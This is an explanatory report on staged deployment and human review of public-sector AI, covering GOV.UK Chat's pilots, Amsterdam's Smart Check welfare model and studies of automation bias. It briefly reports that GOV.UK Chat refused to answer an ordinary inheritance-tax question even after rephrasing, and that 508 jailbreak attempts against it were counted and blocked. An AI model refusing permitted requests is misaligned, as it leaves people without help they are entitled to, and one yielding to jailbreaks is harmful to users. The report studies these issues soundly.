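A 5% release for one week covers 500 of the benefits office's 10,000 applications. Suppose the model harms 0.5% of applicants, for instance by wrongly delaying their payments. A full release would harm about 50 people, while the 5% release would harm two or three. The chance that the 5% release harms at least one person is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 92%.

But the office may not hear about the harm, because letters take days to arrive and many people never complain. If only one harm in ten is reported during the week, the reported rate is 0.05%, and the chance of seeing any harm falls to 1 − 0.9995⁵⁰⁰, or about 22%. Nearly four times out of five, the office would see no reported harm that week and might move on to a release that harms 50 people a week.

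To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harm at that visible rate, the office would need about 6,000 applications. That takes 12 weeks at 5%, or about two and a half weeks at 25%. Either way, the model would harm about 30 people, so the slower release would not reduce the number harmed if harms surfaced immediately.

A longer stage helps because harms surface late. Suppose complaints take four weeks to arrive, and the office spends one week at 5% and one at 25%, then moves to 100%. By the end of the fourth week it would have processed 500 + 2,500 + 10,000 + 10,000 = 23,000 applications and harmed about 115 people before hearing from any of them. If it had stayed at 5% for those four weeks, it would have processed 2,000 applications and harmed about 10 people.

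A stage should therefore last at least as long as a serious harm usually takes to surface, and long enough to collect the number of cases needed. CDDO recommends canary steps of 5%, 25% and 100% for new versions of high-risk models but gives no durations, so a team could complete all three in three days and learn very little.

Staff can shorten the wait by looking for harm themselves. If they review all 500 of the week's decisions and recognise four out of five harms, they have about an 87% chance of finding at least one. Finding one does not prove that the model is worse than the old process, which also harms people. Small early stages are good for catching gross failures, but they often miss modest ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the harm rate from 0.5% to 1%, the office would need to check about 4,700 applications in each group, which takes more than nine weeks at the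 5% stage.

### How GOV.UK Chat reached the public

GOV.UK Chat searches official guidance for pages relevant to a question, passes them to a language model to write an answer, and links to them underneath. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs GOV.UK, began with a prototype in 2023 and tested it in five phases of a couple of weeks each. The first three were internal and included an exercise in which officials tried to make the system misbehave. GDS then tested it with a dozen users, and finally invited 1,000 people to a pilot.

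*The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (Government Digital Service [GDS], 2024) reports that nearly 70% of users found the system's answers useful, based on a survey with 157 responses. But the answers were not accurate enough for GOV.UK, and a few contained invented facts. Some users also dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name. So GDS kept working on the system instead of opening it to the public.

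The web pilot began in November 2024. Markson (2024), in *DSIT ramps up GOV.UK AI Chatbot trial*, reported that Chat would appear on 30 business pages and reach up to 15,000 people. GDS controlled the number of users with a waiting list and worked with tax authority experts to score answers (*We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat*, 2024). It had also rewritten the warnings, and just under 80% of research participants now understood that Chat could be wrong (Government Digital Service, *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat*, 2024).

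GDS reported in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) that 10,136 users asked 23,838 questions in the web pilot. Some questions were so ambiguous that Chat gave no answer, a fault that a small test might have missed. GDS then enabled Chat to ask clarifying questions, and it now answers 88% of questions within its scope.

A four-week test in the GOV.UK app followed in October 2025. Under the official transparency record, DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, up to 2,000 users could take part, and GDS would remove access afterwards. GDS had completed its data protection and security assessments in September. The test drew 641 people, who asked 2,670 questions. In a follow-up survey, 73% found Chat useful, but only 45 people responded, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 59% to 84%.

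Over the whole period, measured accuracy rose from 76% to 90%. GDS credits its data scientists and better underlying models. The users, topics and design also changed, and GDS replaced OpenAI's models with Anthropic's Claude, so it is unclear from these figures how much each change contributed. In its March 2026 account, GDS gives no minimum accuracy for releasing Chat.

During the two pilots, GDS counted 508 attempts to "jailbreak" Chat, or trick it into giving an inappropriate or harmful answer, and reported that the safeguards stopped all of them. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.6%. The true rate may be higher still, because attackers learn from failed attempts and GDS could count only the attempts it recognised. DSIT acknowledges in its record that nobody can guarantee that every attempt will fail.

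On 26 March 2026 the Government Digital Service (GDS) opened Chat to users of the app without publicising it. *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (GDS, 2026) reports that more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions in the seven weeks before the official launch on 14 May, and that Chat performed as well as in the latest pilot. The app had 563,000 registered users by the launch (Trendall, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, 2026), so about 1.4% of them had tried Chat.

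The unannounced release was about the size of a small canary release, but its users were self-selected. Not announcing a release also limits numbers less reliably than a cap, since one popular news story could have brought in many more users. The app needs at least iOS 16 or Android 10, as Computer Weekly noted, which excluded people without a suitable phone. The release could therefore provide little evidence of how Chat works for people who rely on a library computer.

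The largest stage, the web pilot, also tested a narrower service than the one GDS launched. The pilot was for business questions, whereas the public release covers topics from childcare to pensions, with benefits among the most popular. Evidence on how ordinary claimants use Chat probably comes more from the 641 people in the app test and the seven quiet weeks than from the 10,136 people in the web pilot.

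### What the remaining 10% means

If 90% accuracy held during the unannounced release and Chat answered all 15,000 questions, about 1,500 of its answers were inaccurate. The government's launch statement, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, said that some government call centres take around 100,000 calls a day and that Chat could answer up to half of callers' questions. If Chat answered 50,000 questions a day at the same accuracy, 5,000 of those answers would be inaccurate.

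GDS assessors count an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published GOV.UK content. An answer that fails often covers only part of the question, so the 10% is not a rate of false statements.

An answer can mislead people badly by leaving something out. In May 2026 the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group asked Chat whether someone with a pension of £33,000 had to repay a winter heating payment. Chat said they did not, which is right only if their total taxable income from all sources is no more than £35,000. Chat then suggested checking and linked to the right page, but a person who stopped at the first line could have faced an unexpected bill. Chat also wrongly said that no capital gains tax would arise from giving a house to a sister. In *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), the group reported that accuracy on tax questions appeared to be below 90%, although its sample was small.

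GDS could show more clearly what the 10% contains. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) already treats factual accuracy and completeness as separate criteria, so GDS could publish a figure for each. Publishing the share of answers that could cost someone money would be even more useful. Few of these errors will lead to complaints, so regular expert review of real conversations is a better way to find them.

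The 90% figure should also be compared with what people would otherwise do. GDS reports that Chat answers questions about government more accurately than widely used consumer assistants do, but many users would otherwise have searched GOV.UK or phoned a helpline. GDS did not directly compare Chat with search in its 2023 experiment. DSIT later reported in its record that Chat was faster and easier than browsing GOV.UK and "comparable to using GOV.UK Search", which is a modest advantage to weigh against the errors. Users did find Chat a better starting point for exploring a topic.

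The launch statement promised "clear, reliable answers instantly", but the terms of use (Government Digital Service, *GOV.UK Chat*, 2025) make users responsible for checking that the answers are accurate. The staged tests had already shown that some people trust anything with the GOV.UK name on it, and these people are the least likely to check.

### Developments since the launch

Chat can also be too cautious. Flanagan, a writer for the consumer group Which?, asked it how to reduce inheritance tax and could not get an answer even after rephrasing the question. GDS designed Chat to refuse requests for advice, which prevents some harmful answers but sends people elsewhere. Outsiders found both the refusals and the wrong tax answers by asking the questions their own readers ask. An agency could invite such groups to test a chatbot this way before launch.

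In July 2026 Chat was still available only in the app, according to Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). GDS plans to start testing ways to add it to the website later in the year. In August GDS still called Chat "an experimental AI tool" and was working on helping people with little experience of AI to ask their first question (*Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app*, 2026).

In June 2026, DSIT's public transparency record still described a four-week test for at most 2,000 people, although anyone with the app could use Chat by then. Under CDDO's model, an out-of-date record is a reason to pause a service of medium risk or higher.

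GDS is also exploring versions of Chat that carry out simple transactions or pass users to a department's support staff, according to *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025). A version that submits forms would need to start again from an offline test, because the pilots so far have tested only answers that a person could check before acting.

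## Learning from a pilot that was stopped: Amsterdam's welfare screening model

Between 2019 and 2023, the city of Amsterdam built and tested Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation, much like the model in the illustrative benefits office. After the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, city officials wanted to show that such a model could be fair. The case is unusually well documented because the city let journalists test the model. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, data protection law barred the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists sent their tests to city staff, who ran them and returned the totals.

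### The aim and the model

An Amsterdam caseworker reads each welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit the home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to a city official's figures in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted a model to do the initial screening so that the city could investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of its investigations. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer residents facing debt collection.

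Smart Check calculated a risk score from 15 features, including past benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. Applications that scored above 0.56 went on to further investigation. The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model whose scores people can trace back to individual features, and trained it on about 3,400 past investigations.

Smart Check's features did not include sex, nationality or age, but other features can act as proxies for them. *The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022) gives the example of a school whose admissions model rejects nearly all foreign applicants. The school removes nationality from the model, but the results stay the same because postcodes are closely related to nationality. Smart Check also left out postcodes, but its designers knew that the remaining features might correlate with protected characteristics.

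### A test without consequences

In May 2022 the city ran the model on applications from the previous year. Experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no effect on the applicants. The model was 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women, and about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one.

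The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which agencies rarely do before they release a model. Caseworkers had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the team reweighted the training data. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose past cases had merited investigation and more to those whose cases had not, and did the reverse for Western applicants. Suppose 60 of 100 past cases in one group were worth investigating, and 40 of 100 in another. If each of the 60 counts as five-sixths of a case and each of the other 40 in that group counts as one and a quarter, the weighted split is 50 to 50. The reverse weights produce the same split in the second group, so group membership no longer helps to predict which cases are worth investigating.

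After reweighting, the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests it was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the team had corrected only for nationality, and the city had not checked for bias against parents. Full-time parents with sound applications had already been more likely than other people to be wrongly flagged, and the reweighting widened that gap, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

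### Four measures of fairness

The figure of 30% depends on how the city chose to measure fairness. It divided the number of people wrongly flagged in each group by everyone in that group, and aimed to make this share equal. Lighthouse Reports published the results of the original model on this measure and three others:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the whole group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
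| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigation (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The false positive rate is the false-alarm rate from the benefits office example. By this measure, the model was 70% more likely to wrongly flag a non-Dutch applicant than a Dutch one, more than twice the disparity that the city's measure showed. The false discovery rate, however, was higher for Dutch applicants, meaning that a flag on a Dutch applicant was more often a mistake.

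The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. It rejected the false discovery rate because it thought that measure focused too much on the model's efficiency. The measure it chose is also more practical, because staff can calculate it by checking only the flagged applications. To calculate the false positive rate, they would also need to know how many unflagged applications were sound. *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (Weerts, 2026), a study for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, explains that agencies cannot estimate that rate reliably if they know the truth only about people they chose to investigate.

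Weerts notes that under discrimination law, being selected for a check counts as a disadvantage in itself, even if no penalty follows. The gap between 34.6% and 53.0% could therefore need an objective justification regardless of the error rates. None of these measures can replace a court's judgement of the context.

### Why the measures conflict

The table implies that about 47% of Dutch applicants and 60% of non-Dutch applicants needed investigation. Among Dutch applicants, 13.7% of the whole group were wrongly flagged, and these people made up 25.9% of those who did not need investigation. The share who did not need investigation was therefore 13.7 ÷ 25.9, or about 53%. The same calculation gives 40% for non-Dutch applicants.

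Suppose the city had adjusted the model until it wrongly flagged 15% of each group. The burden on each group would be equal, but the false positive rate would be 15 ÷ 53, or 28%, for Dutch applicants and 15 ÷ 40, or 37.5%, for non-Dutch ones. A non-Dutch person with a sound application would still run a higher risk of being flagged. In general, if s is the share of a group wrongly flagged and p is the share that needs investigation, the false positive rate is s ÷ (1 − p). Two groups with the same s and different values of p therefore have different false positive rates, unless s is zero.

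The false discovery rate, the share of flags that are wrong, would also differ between the groups. If the model still correctly flagged 20.9% of Dutch applicants and 35.4% of non-Dutch applicants, as it did originally, the rate would be 42% for Dutch applicants and 30% for non-Dutch applicants, doubling the gap from 6 points to 12. The city could close the gap by also equalising the share of applicants correctly flagged, but the model would then have to miss a larger proportion of the real cases among non-Dutch applicants.

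A more accurate model can reduce bias on several definitions at once, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in concluding that reducing bias on one definition always increases it on another. But no model can eliminate bias on every definition while the underlying rates differ between groups. Even a perfect model would flag 47% of one group and 60% of the other.

Those underlying rates are also uncertain, because they depend on staff judgements about which cases were worth investigating, which the city admitted were subjective. If staff judged non-Dutch applicants more harshly, the true rate for that group would be below 60%, and some of the model's flags counted as correct would be wrong.

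### The live pilot

In 2023 the city piloted the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. Accounts of the pilot's length range from three to five months. Bias returned, but in the opposite direction: the model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Caseworkers had also been more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants. Lighthouse Reports also found that the number of investigations rose, while the chance that an investigation was warranted barely changed.

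The City of Amsterdam's final evaluation was more favourable. It found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the bias analysis was inconclusive. The disagreement about performance is hard to settle because the journalists' totals came from the city, which could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

"Inconclusive" may be a fair description of the bias result, because 1,600 applications is a small sample for this purpose. Suppose half came from men and half from women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would be 12.2%, a difference of 2.2 points. The 95% margin of error would be about 3.1 points, so chance could explain the difference. If the model had wrongly flagged 30% of the men, the difference would be 6.6 points with a margin of 4.6, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

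In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not be sure it would prevent unintended discrimination. The city council agreed in April 2024. The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

### Training data and the threshold

More than half of the past investigations in the training data were labelled "investigation worthy". In ordinary work, caseworkers flagged only about 7% of applicants. A model trained on those investigations will overestimate risk among ordinary applicants unless somebody adjusts its scores.

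As a rough illustration, suppose half the training cases were worth investigating, and those scoring 0.56 had a 56% chance of being worth investigating, or odds of 0.56 ÷ 0.44 = 1.27. If 7% of ordinary applications are worth investigating, the odds before looking at any features are 0.07 ÷ 0.93 = 0.075, instead of 1 as in the training cases. Multiplying 1.27 by 0.075 gives odds of about 0.096, so an ordinary application scoring 0.56 would have about a 9% chance of being worth investigating. It would need a score of about 0.94 to have a 56% chance.

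This assumes that the two sets of cases differed only in how many were worth investigating, but staff had usually found something suspicious before they opened an investigation, so the model had few ordinary, sound applications to learn from. Lighthouse Reports judged that the pilot's threshold was probably too low and that raising it would easily have reduced the number of flags. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and a higher threshold might not have removed it.

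Before a model affects anyone, a week of shadow running can show that it flags too many cases. Smart Check was meant to reduce investigations, so flagging more cases than caseworkers did would have been a clear reason not to proceed.

### Did caseworkers review the same applications?

The two main published accounts disagree about whether the pilot ran the model alongside the old process. Pulitzer Center reports that a human would review each application at the same time as the model. Lighthouse Reports, a partner in the same investigation, writes that the model fully replaced the old process during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two.

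The city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, fits the second account better. Every application went to Smart Check first. An enforcement employee then checked the flagged ones, while income support staff handled the rest and could still refer a case for investigation. The first account may be referring to this work by staff, but it happened only after the model had sorted the applications. The entry describes the plan for the pilot, so it does not prove that staff followed it.

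If they did, the city had no record of which applications a caseworker would have flagged unaided. Any claim that the model did better or worse than caseworkers would then depend on a comparison with their earlier results, and a change in the applicants could explain the difference.

In a usable comparison, caseworkers would have recorded their own choice for each application before seeing the model's. Investigators would then have checked every application that either the caseworker or the model flagged, plus a random sample of those both had passed. Data professionals told Weerts about two obstacles to random sampling: inspectors see little point in checking people who almost certainly broke no rules, and rare violations require very large samples. Checking only the paperwork would be less intrusive than a full investigation, but it would miss some problems.

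### Should the city have scored applicants at all?

In March 2022, before the first test, the Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and interest groups, told the city to stop. The city removed variables the council objected to, such as age, but went ahead despite the council's objection to using the model at all. The council estimated that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and it considered processing everyone's personal data to find them disproportionate.

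Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, recommended ending the project in November 2023. He argued that the model would inevitably risk automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown it to be useful enough to justify that risk. He had warned earlier that correcting for nationality would not guarantee fairness to women with a migration background, or to such women in certain postcodes, and that these biases would be hard to detect. Amnesty International (2023) similarly holds that it is practically impossible to build such systems without bias.

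Bias is a weaker objection to the model if the alternative is a biased caseworker. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member of the council, said the council had always considered the existing process discriminatory. The objection about proportionality would apply even to a model that treated every group alike. But Amsterdam's staff already read every application and investigated some, so dropping the model did not end the scrutiny. Anyone who finds that scrutiny disproportionate has reason to want fewer investigations by people too.

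De Zwart suggested that the city look instead for people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. The same techniques would then do much less damage when they failed, because a wrong flag might waste some of a staff member's time and send the resident an unnecessary letter.

The project staff thought the results justified more work, and Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about twelve more months to test and refine the model. At the pilot's pace, that would have brought roughly 4,000 to 6,000 more applications. In the illustration above, 4,000 applications would have cut the margin of error to about 1.9 points, just enough to distinguish a difference of 2.2 points from chance. But the model would have wrongly flagged about 440 people. Shadow running could have provided much of the evidence without exposing applicants to the model's mistakes, although it would not have answered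 the council's objection.

De Koning acknowledged that the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination. No test of any length could have done so. The city could instead have set acceptance thresholds before the pilot, including the largest gap between groups it would tolerate. Without them, any sign of bias was hard to defend politically. Groot Wassink later said critics would have been right to attack a pilot that showed enormous bias.

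### The return to caseworkers

Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called the decision to stop "a bit like no decision", because the city went back to a process that had its own biases. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why AI should have to meet a higher standard than staff. One answer is that a model repeats its mistakes across the whole caseload. That supports stricter limits for the model, but an agency should still check its staff's decisions for bias, because human selection can be badly skewed. Weerts reports that staff at DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, picked students with a non-European migration background for home visits six times as often as other students.

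The City of Amsterdam's 2024 draft letter to the council, *Raadsinformatiebrief Afdoening motie*, lists the safeguards in the human process. A second person checks each decision, staff can take training on prejudice, and the city does not ask about or record applicants' religion or origin. Not recording origin may prevent some prejudice, but it also makes bias harder to measure, and complaints are a poor substitute for that data. The letter counts 301 complaints about treatment in three years, and only four since 2020 whose subject line mentioned discrimination.

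The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but by June 2025 had postponed it several times. The city could do much of that work without a model by having investigators check a random sample of applications and comparing their findings with the caseworkers' choices.

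## Making human review work

Amsterdam dropped its model and went back to caseworkers. An agency that keeps its model usually has staff review the output, and must decide which cases they see and when.

### Four ways to arrange review

| Arrangement | Errors it can catch | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves every output | Mistakes visible in the case file, before they take effect | Mistakes that a hurried reviewer waves through |
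| A person reviews only flagged or uncertain cases | Wrong flags, and errors in cases the system finds hard | Confident mistakes, and cases the system should have flagged |
| A person checks a random sample | Faults that recur across the caseload | Rare faults, and most individual errors |
| A person acts only on appeal | Errors that the applicant notices and can contest | Errors that nobody notices or has the means to contest |

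*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual names for three human oversight roles. A human "in the loop" approves each decision, one "on the loop" monitors the system and steps in on exceptions, and one "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall performance. Appeals don't fit neatly into any of these roles because they start only after a decision has taken effect.

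In the illustrative benefits office, the model flags 1,210 of 10,000 applications a week. The 8,790 it does not flag include 60 that need investigation, and staff who review only the flags will miss them. A random sample of 200 unflagged applications would include only one or two of the 60 on average. Sampling is much better at finding common faults. If a data error affected 2% of unflagged applications, the same sample would have a 98% chance of including at least one. The office therefore has reason to review every flagged application and a sample of the rest.

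### Green's critique

Rules on government AI rely heavily on human review. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, a restriction an agency can get around by having someone click "approve". Fourteen stressed that staff were free to disagree with the algorithm. The other seven required human involvement to be "meaningful", but none defined the word precisely.

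Green's main objection is that people are bad at judging an algorithm's output. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes, which can be harder than making the prediction themselves. Police in London, for example, judged facial recognition matches correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often override risk scores, but typically to detain people the tool recommended releasing. They have also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

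### Automation bias and selective adherence

Automation bias means following a system's wrong advice, or failing to act because the system gave no warning, when other evidence should have prompted doubt. At the benefits office, a reviewer with this bias would pass on wrong flags regardless of who the applicant was. Selective adherence means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. A reviewer prone to this might clear a wrong flag on an applicant with a local name but pass on an identical one for an applicant with a foreign name.

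Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran experiments in which participants received predictions of teachers' performance from either an algorithm or a human expert. When other evidence contradicted the prediction, participants did not defer to the algorithm more than to the expert. But they were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance, from either source, if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The researchers did not find this bias when they repeated the test with Dutch civil servants soon after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made officials more alert to discrimination.

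*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a later, larger experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each compared 12 pairs of job or loan applicants and chose one from each pair. Some had no AI, some had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and others had a biased AI that favoured men and Germans. The professionals followed the fair and biased AIs equally often, although the researchers had told them that relying on the biased one could lead them to discriminate. Those without AI favoured women. The fair AI removed that preference, and the biased AI turned it into a preference for men. Participants also overrode the AI partly to suit their own preferences, so both the software and its reviewers contributed to the bias.

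Human review can reduce bias without removing it. In a study of recruiters, *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), the AI's recommendations scored at most 0.70 on a measure of gender fairness. The shortlists that recruiters drew from those recommendations scored 0.79, close to the 0.81 for manual searches.

Experts doing their own jobs may be less prone to automation bias than many experiments suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online crowdworkers, who knew little about the task and had little stake in it. All four that found no bias used experts on familiar tasks.

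### Caseworkers with a chatbot

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment on language models. It tested 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for food assistance. The researchers gave each caseworker 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the programme's rules. A control group of 31 worked unaided, and the other 94 saw chatbot suggestions. The researchers had written these suggestions into the test, so they could set the chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53% to 100%.

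Unaided caseworkers got 49% of the questions right. Those with a chatbot that was 96% to 100% accurate did 27 percentage points better, while a chatbot that was 53% to 73% accurate added only 8 points. On the 35 questions for which the researchers had prepared both correct and wrong advice, a correct suggestion raised accuracy by about 35 points and a wrong one lowered it by 18.

Wrong advice did the most damage on easy questions, which at least 75% of unaided caseworkers answered correctly. It cut accuracy on them by about two-thirds, or 50 percentage points, while correct advice added only about 10. At those rates, a chatbot has to be right more than five times in six to improve accuracy on easy questions. The estimate is rough because only four of the 35 questions were easy, but it suggests that an agency should test a chatbot separately on such questions, since a good overall average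 can hide harm there.

Caseworkers also ignored good advice. Those whose chatbot was always right still answered only 65% of hard questions correctly. Caseworkers could not tell good chatbots from bad ones. The correlation between their estimate of their chatbot's accuracy and its actual accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Telling staff to use their judgement about when to trust the chatbot would therefore have achieved little.

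These caseworkers advise applicants but do not decide claims, and they had agreed not to look anything up during the experiment. Staff who can open the policy manual might catch more errors if they have time. The chatbot saved almost no time in the experiment, as the typical question took 37 seconds with it and 38 without.

### Evidence from child protection

Field trials have been more encouraging. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial covering 4,681 cases in which US child protection teams decided which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a random set of families, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would later enter foster care, but were free to ignore it. Children in those families had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the other families, although the teams investigated no more families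 overall.

The teams did not simply investigate the cases with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that the tool freed them to look at information the score did not capture, such as a recent change in the family's circumstances. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone. This estimate is less certain than the fall in injuries, because the trial had no group in which the tool made the decisions alone.

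Staff can also discount a score almost entirely. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of discussions about 207 reports in Douglas County, Colorado. A similar score was on screen during some of the discussions. Caseworkers paid little attention to middling scores. When a score contradicted their view, they argued that the tool gave too much weight to family history and lacked context. The researchers found only two decisions that changed because of a high score.

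Staff may also react in ways nobody planned. In *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, Arni and Körtner (2026) gave caseworkers in public employment agencies predictions of how long each job seeker would be out of work, to direct help towards people at risk of long-term unemployment. Caseworkers changed how they spent their effort, but not in the intended way. An agency therefore needs to measure what happens to applicants as well as how often staff agree with the system.

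### Seven and a half minutes per case

Suppose the benefits office has four reviewers who screen the model's flags before any reach the investigators. The 1,210 flags a week come to 242 a day, or about 60 for each reviewer. In a working day of seven and a half hours, each reviewer has about seven and a half minutes per case. If breaks, meetings and phone calls take two hours, that falls to about five and a half minutes.

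In that time a reviewer can check that the documents are attached, compare declared earnings with a payroll record already on screen and spot a mistyped date. They can't read six months of bank statements, find an interpreter or wait for an employer to reply. Review may therefore help people with the most complicated lives least. A flag caused by a typing error will be easy to clear, while one caused by irregular earnings may go to the investigators because the reviewer had no time to understand it.

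The office can spend less time on simple cases and more on the rest. If a reviewer clears 45 simple cases in four minutes each, the other 15 can have 18 minutes each. Someone still has to identify the simple cases, and a wrong flag can look convincing at first.

Giving every case 20 minutes would take about 403 hours a week, or 11 reviewers instead of four. The office could instead raise the model's threshold to cut the flags to 500 a week. Four reviewers would then have 18 minutes per case, but the model would miss more real cases. The office should make this calculation before release, because the number of flags limits how carefully reviewers can check each case.

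### What improves review

Reviewers need the authority to overrule the system, but authority alone does not improve their decisions. The judges in Green's examples had that authority, as did the professionals who overrode a fair AI to suit their own preferences. Participants in the European experiment asked for clearer guidance on when to override. The benefits office could list acceptable reasons for clearing a flag, such as a payroll record that explains the discrepancy, and let reviewers use reasons it did not foresee.

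Disagreeing with an AI's recommendation should take reviewers no more work than agreeing with it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people in which participants corrected fewer of an AI's errors when doing so took extra effort. Some agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for each override. This may deter careless overrides, but it also gives staff an incentive to agree. Asking for a short reason either way would remove the difference in effort.

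Another method is to have reviewers read the case file and record a provisional decision before they see the AI's output. Green cites experiments in which this improved people's decisions, and considers it promising but in need of more testing. It is hard to do properly at the benefits office, because reviewers know that the model flagged every case in the queue. The office could mix in its weekly sample of 200 unflagged applications without marking them. That would raise each reviewer's load to about 70 cases a day and cut the time per case to under six and a half minutes, so the office would need a fifth reviewer to get back to about eight minutes.

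Reviewers also need the original case file, because an AI summary may leave out a note that would have changed the decision. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), a study with a Canadian child welfare agency, found that language models could not correctly identify which case notes were relevant to a family's goals, especially in complex cases.

Planted test cases, whose answers the office already knows, show whether reviewers notice errors. Gosciak and colleagues used deliberately wrong suggestions in a similar way. Their experiment supports using planted cases to measure this, but it does not show that planting them makes staff more careful. The benefits office could give each reviewer one test case a day, mixing wrong flags with correct ones so that reviewers can't score well by clearing every case they suspect is a test. Staff should know that the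 tests exist, and no real person should receive a letter or face a delay because of one.

Four reviewers would each check 20 test cases in four weeks, or 80 in total. If the team got 56 right, or 70%, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 59% to 79%. For one reviewer who got 14 of 20 right, also 70%, it would run from about 48% to 85%. The results can therefore show that the team's review is weak long before they justify criticising an individual.

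Override rates take less work to collect but are easy to misread. Of the office's 1,210 flags, 970 are wrong, so perfect reviewers would clear about 80% of all flags. Reviewers who cleared 80% at random would have the same override rate, but they would let 192 of the 240 real cases go and leave 194 sound applications under suspicion. A very low rate is more informative, because if reviewers cleared only 5% of flags, at least 900 sound applications a week would still go to the investigators.

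Experienced staff can check whether the overrides are right by deciding a random sample of flagged cases again without seeing the reviewer's decision. The office can then calculate the share of wrong flags that reviewers cleared and the share of correct flags that they cleared by mistake. With enough cases, comparing both shares between groups of applicants could also reveal selective adherence.

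The evidence for protecting reviewers' time is less direct. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites research suggesting that time pressure and complex tasks increase over-reliance on automated advice, while having to answer to others for a decision reduces it. *Routinized Deference* (2025), a working paper on US child protection from 2010 to 2023, reports that investigators confirmed a substantially smaller share of cases after agencies adopted predictive tools. It argues that staff short of time default to the algorithm's recommendation. National case data can't show what individual workers were thinking, so other explanations are possible. An agency could test whether more time helps by randomly giving some reviewers fewer cases and comparing how many planted errors each group catches.

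The evidence for training and explanations is weaker than their popularity suggests. Green cites studies in which automation bias persisted after training, and others in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. US federal agencies must train and assess the people who operate high-impact AI, and they could base part of that assessment on how those people handle planted cases.

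### Who is to blame when review fails

Green argues that requiring human review lets agency leaders and suppliers shift the blame for a bad system onto frontline staff. Detroit police arrested a man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed the investigation and said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". The detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

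The same could happen at the benefits office. A manager who accepts 970 wrong flags a week and hires four reviewers has already decided that each case will get a few minutes. If a reviewer then misses a wrong flag, the manager's choices contributed as much as the reviewer's mistake.

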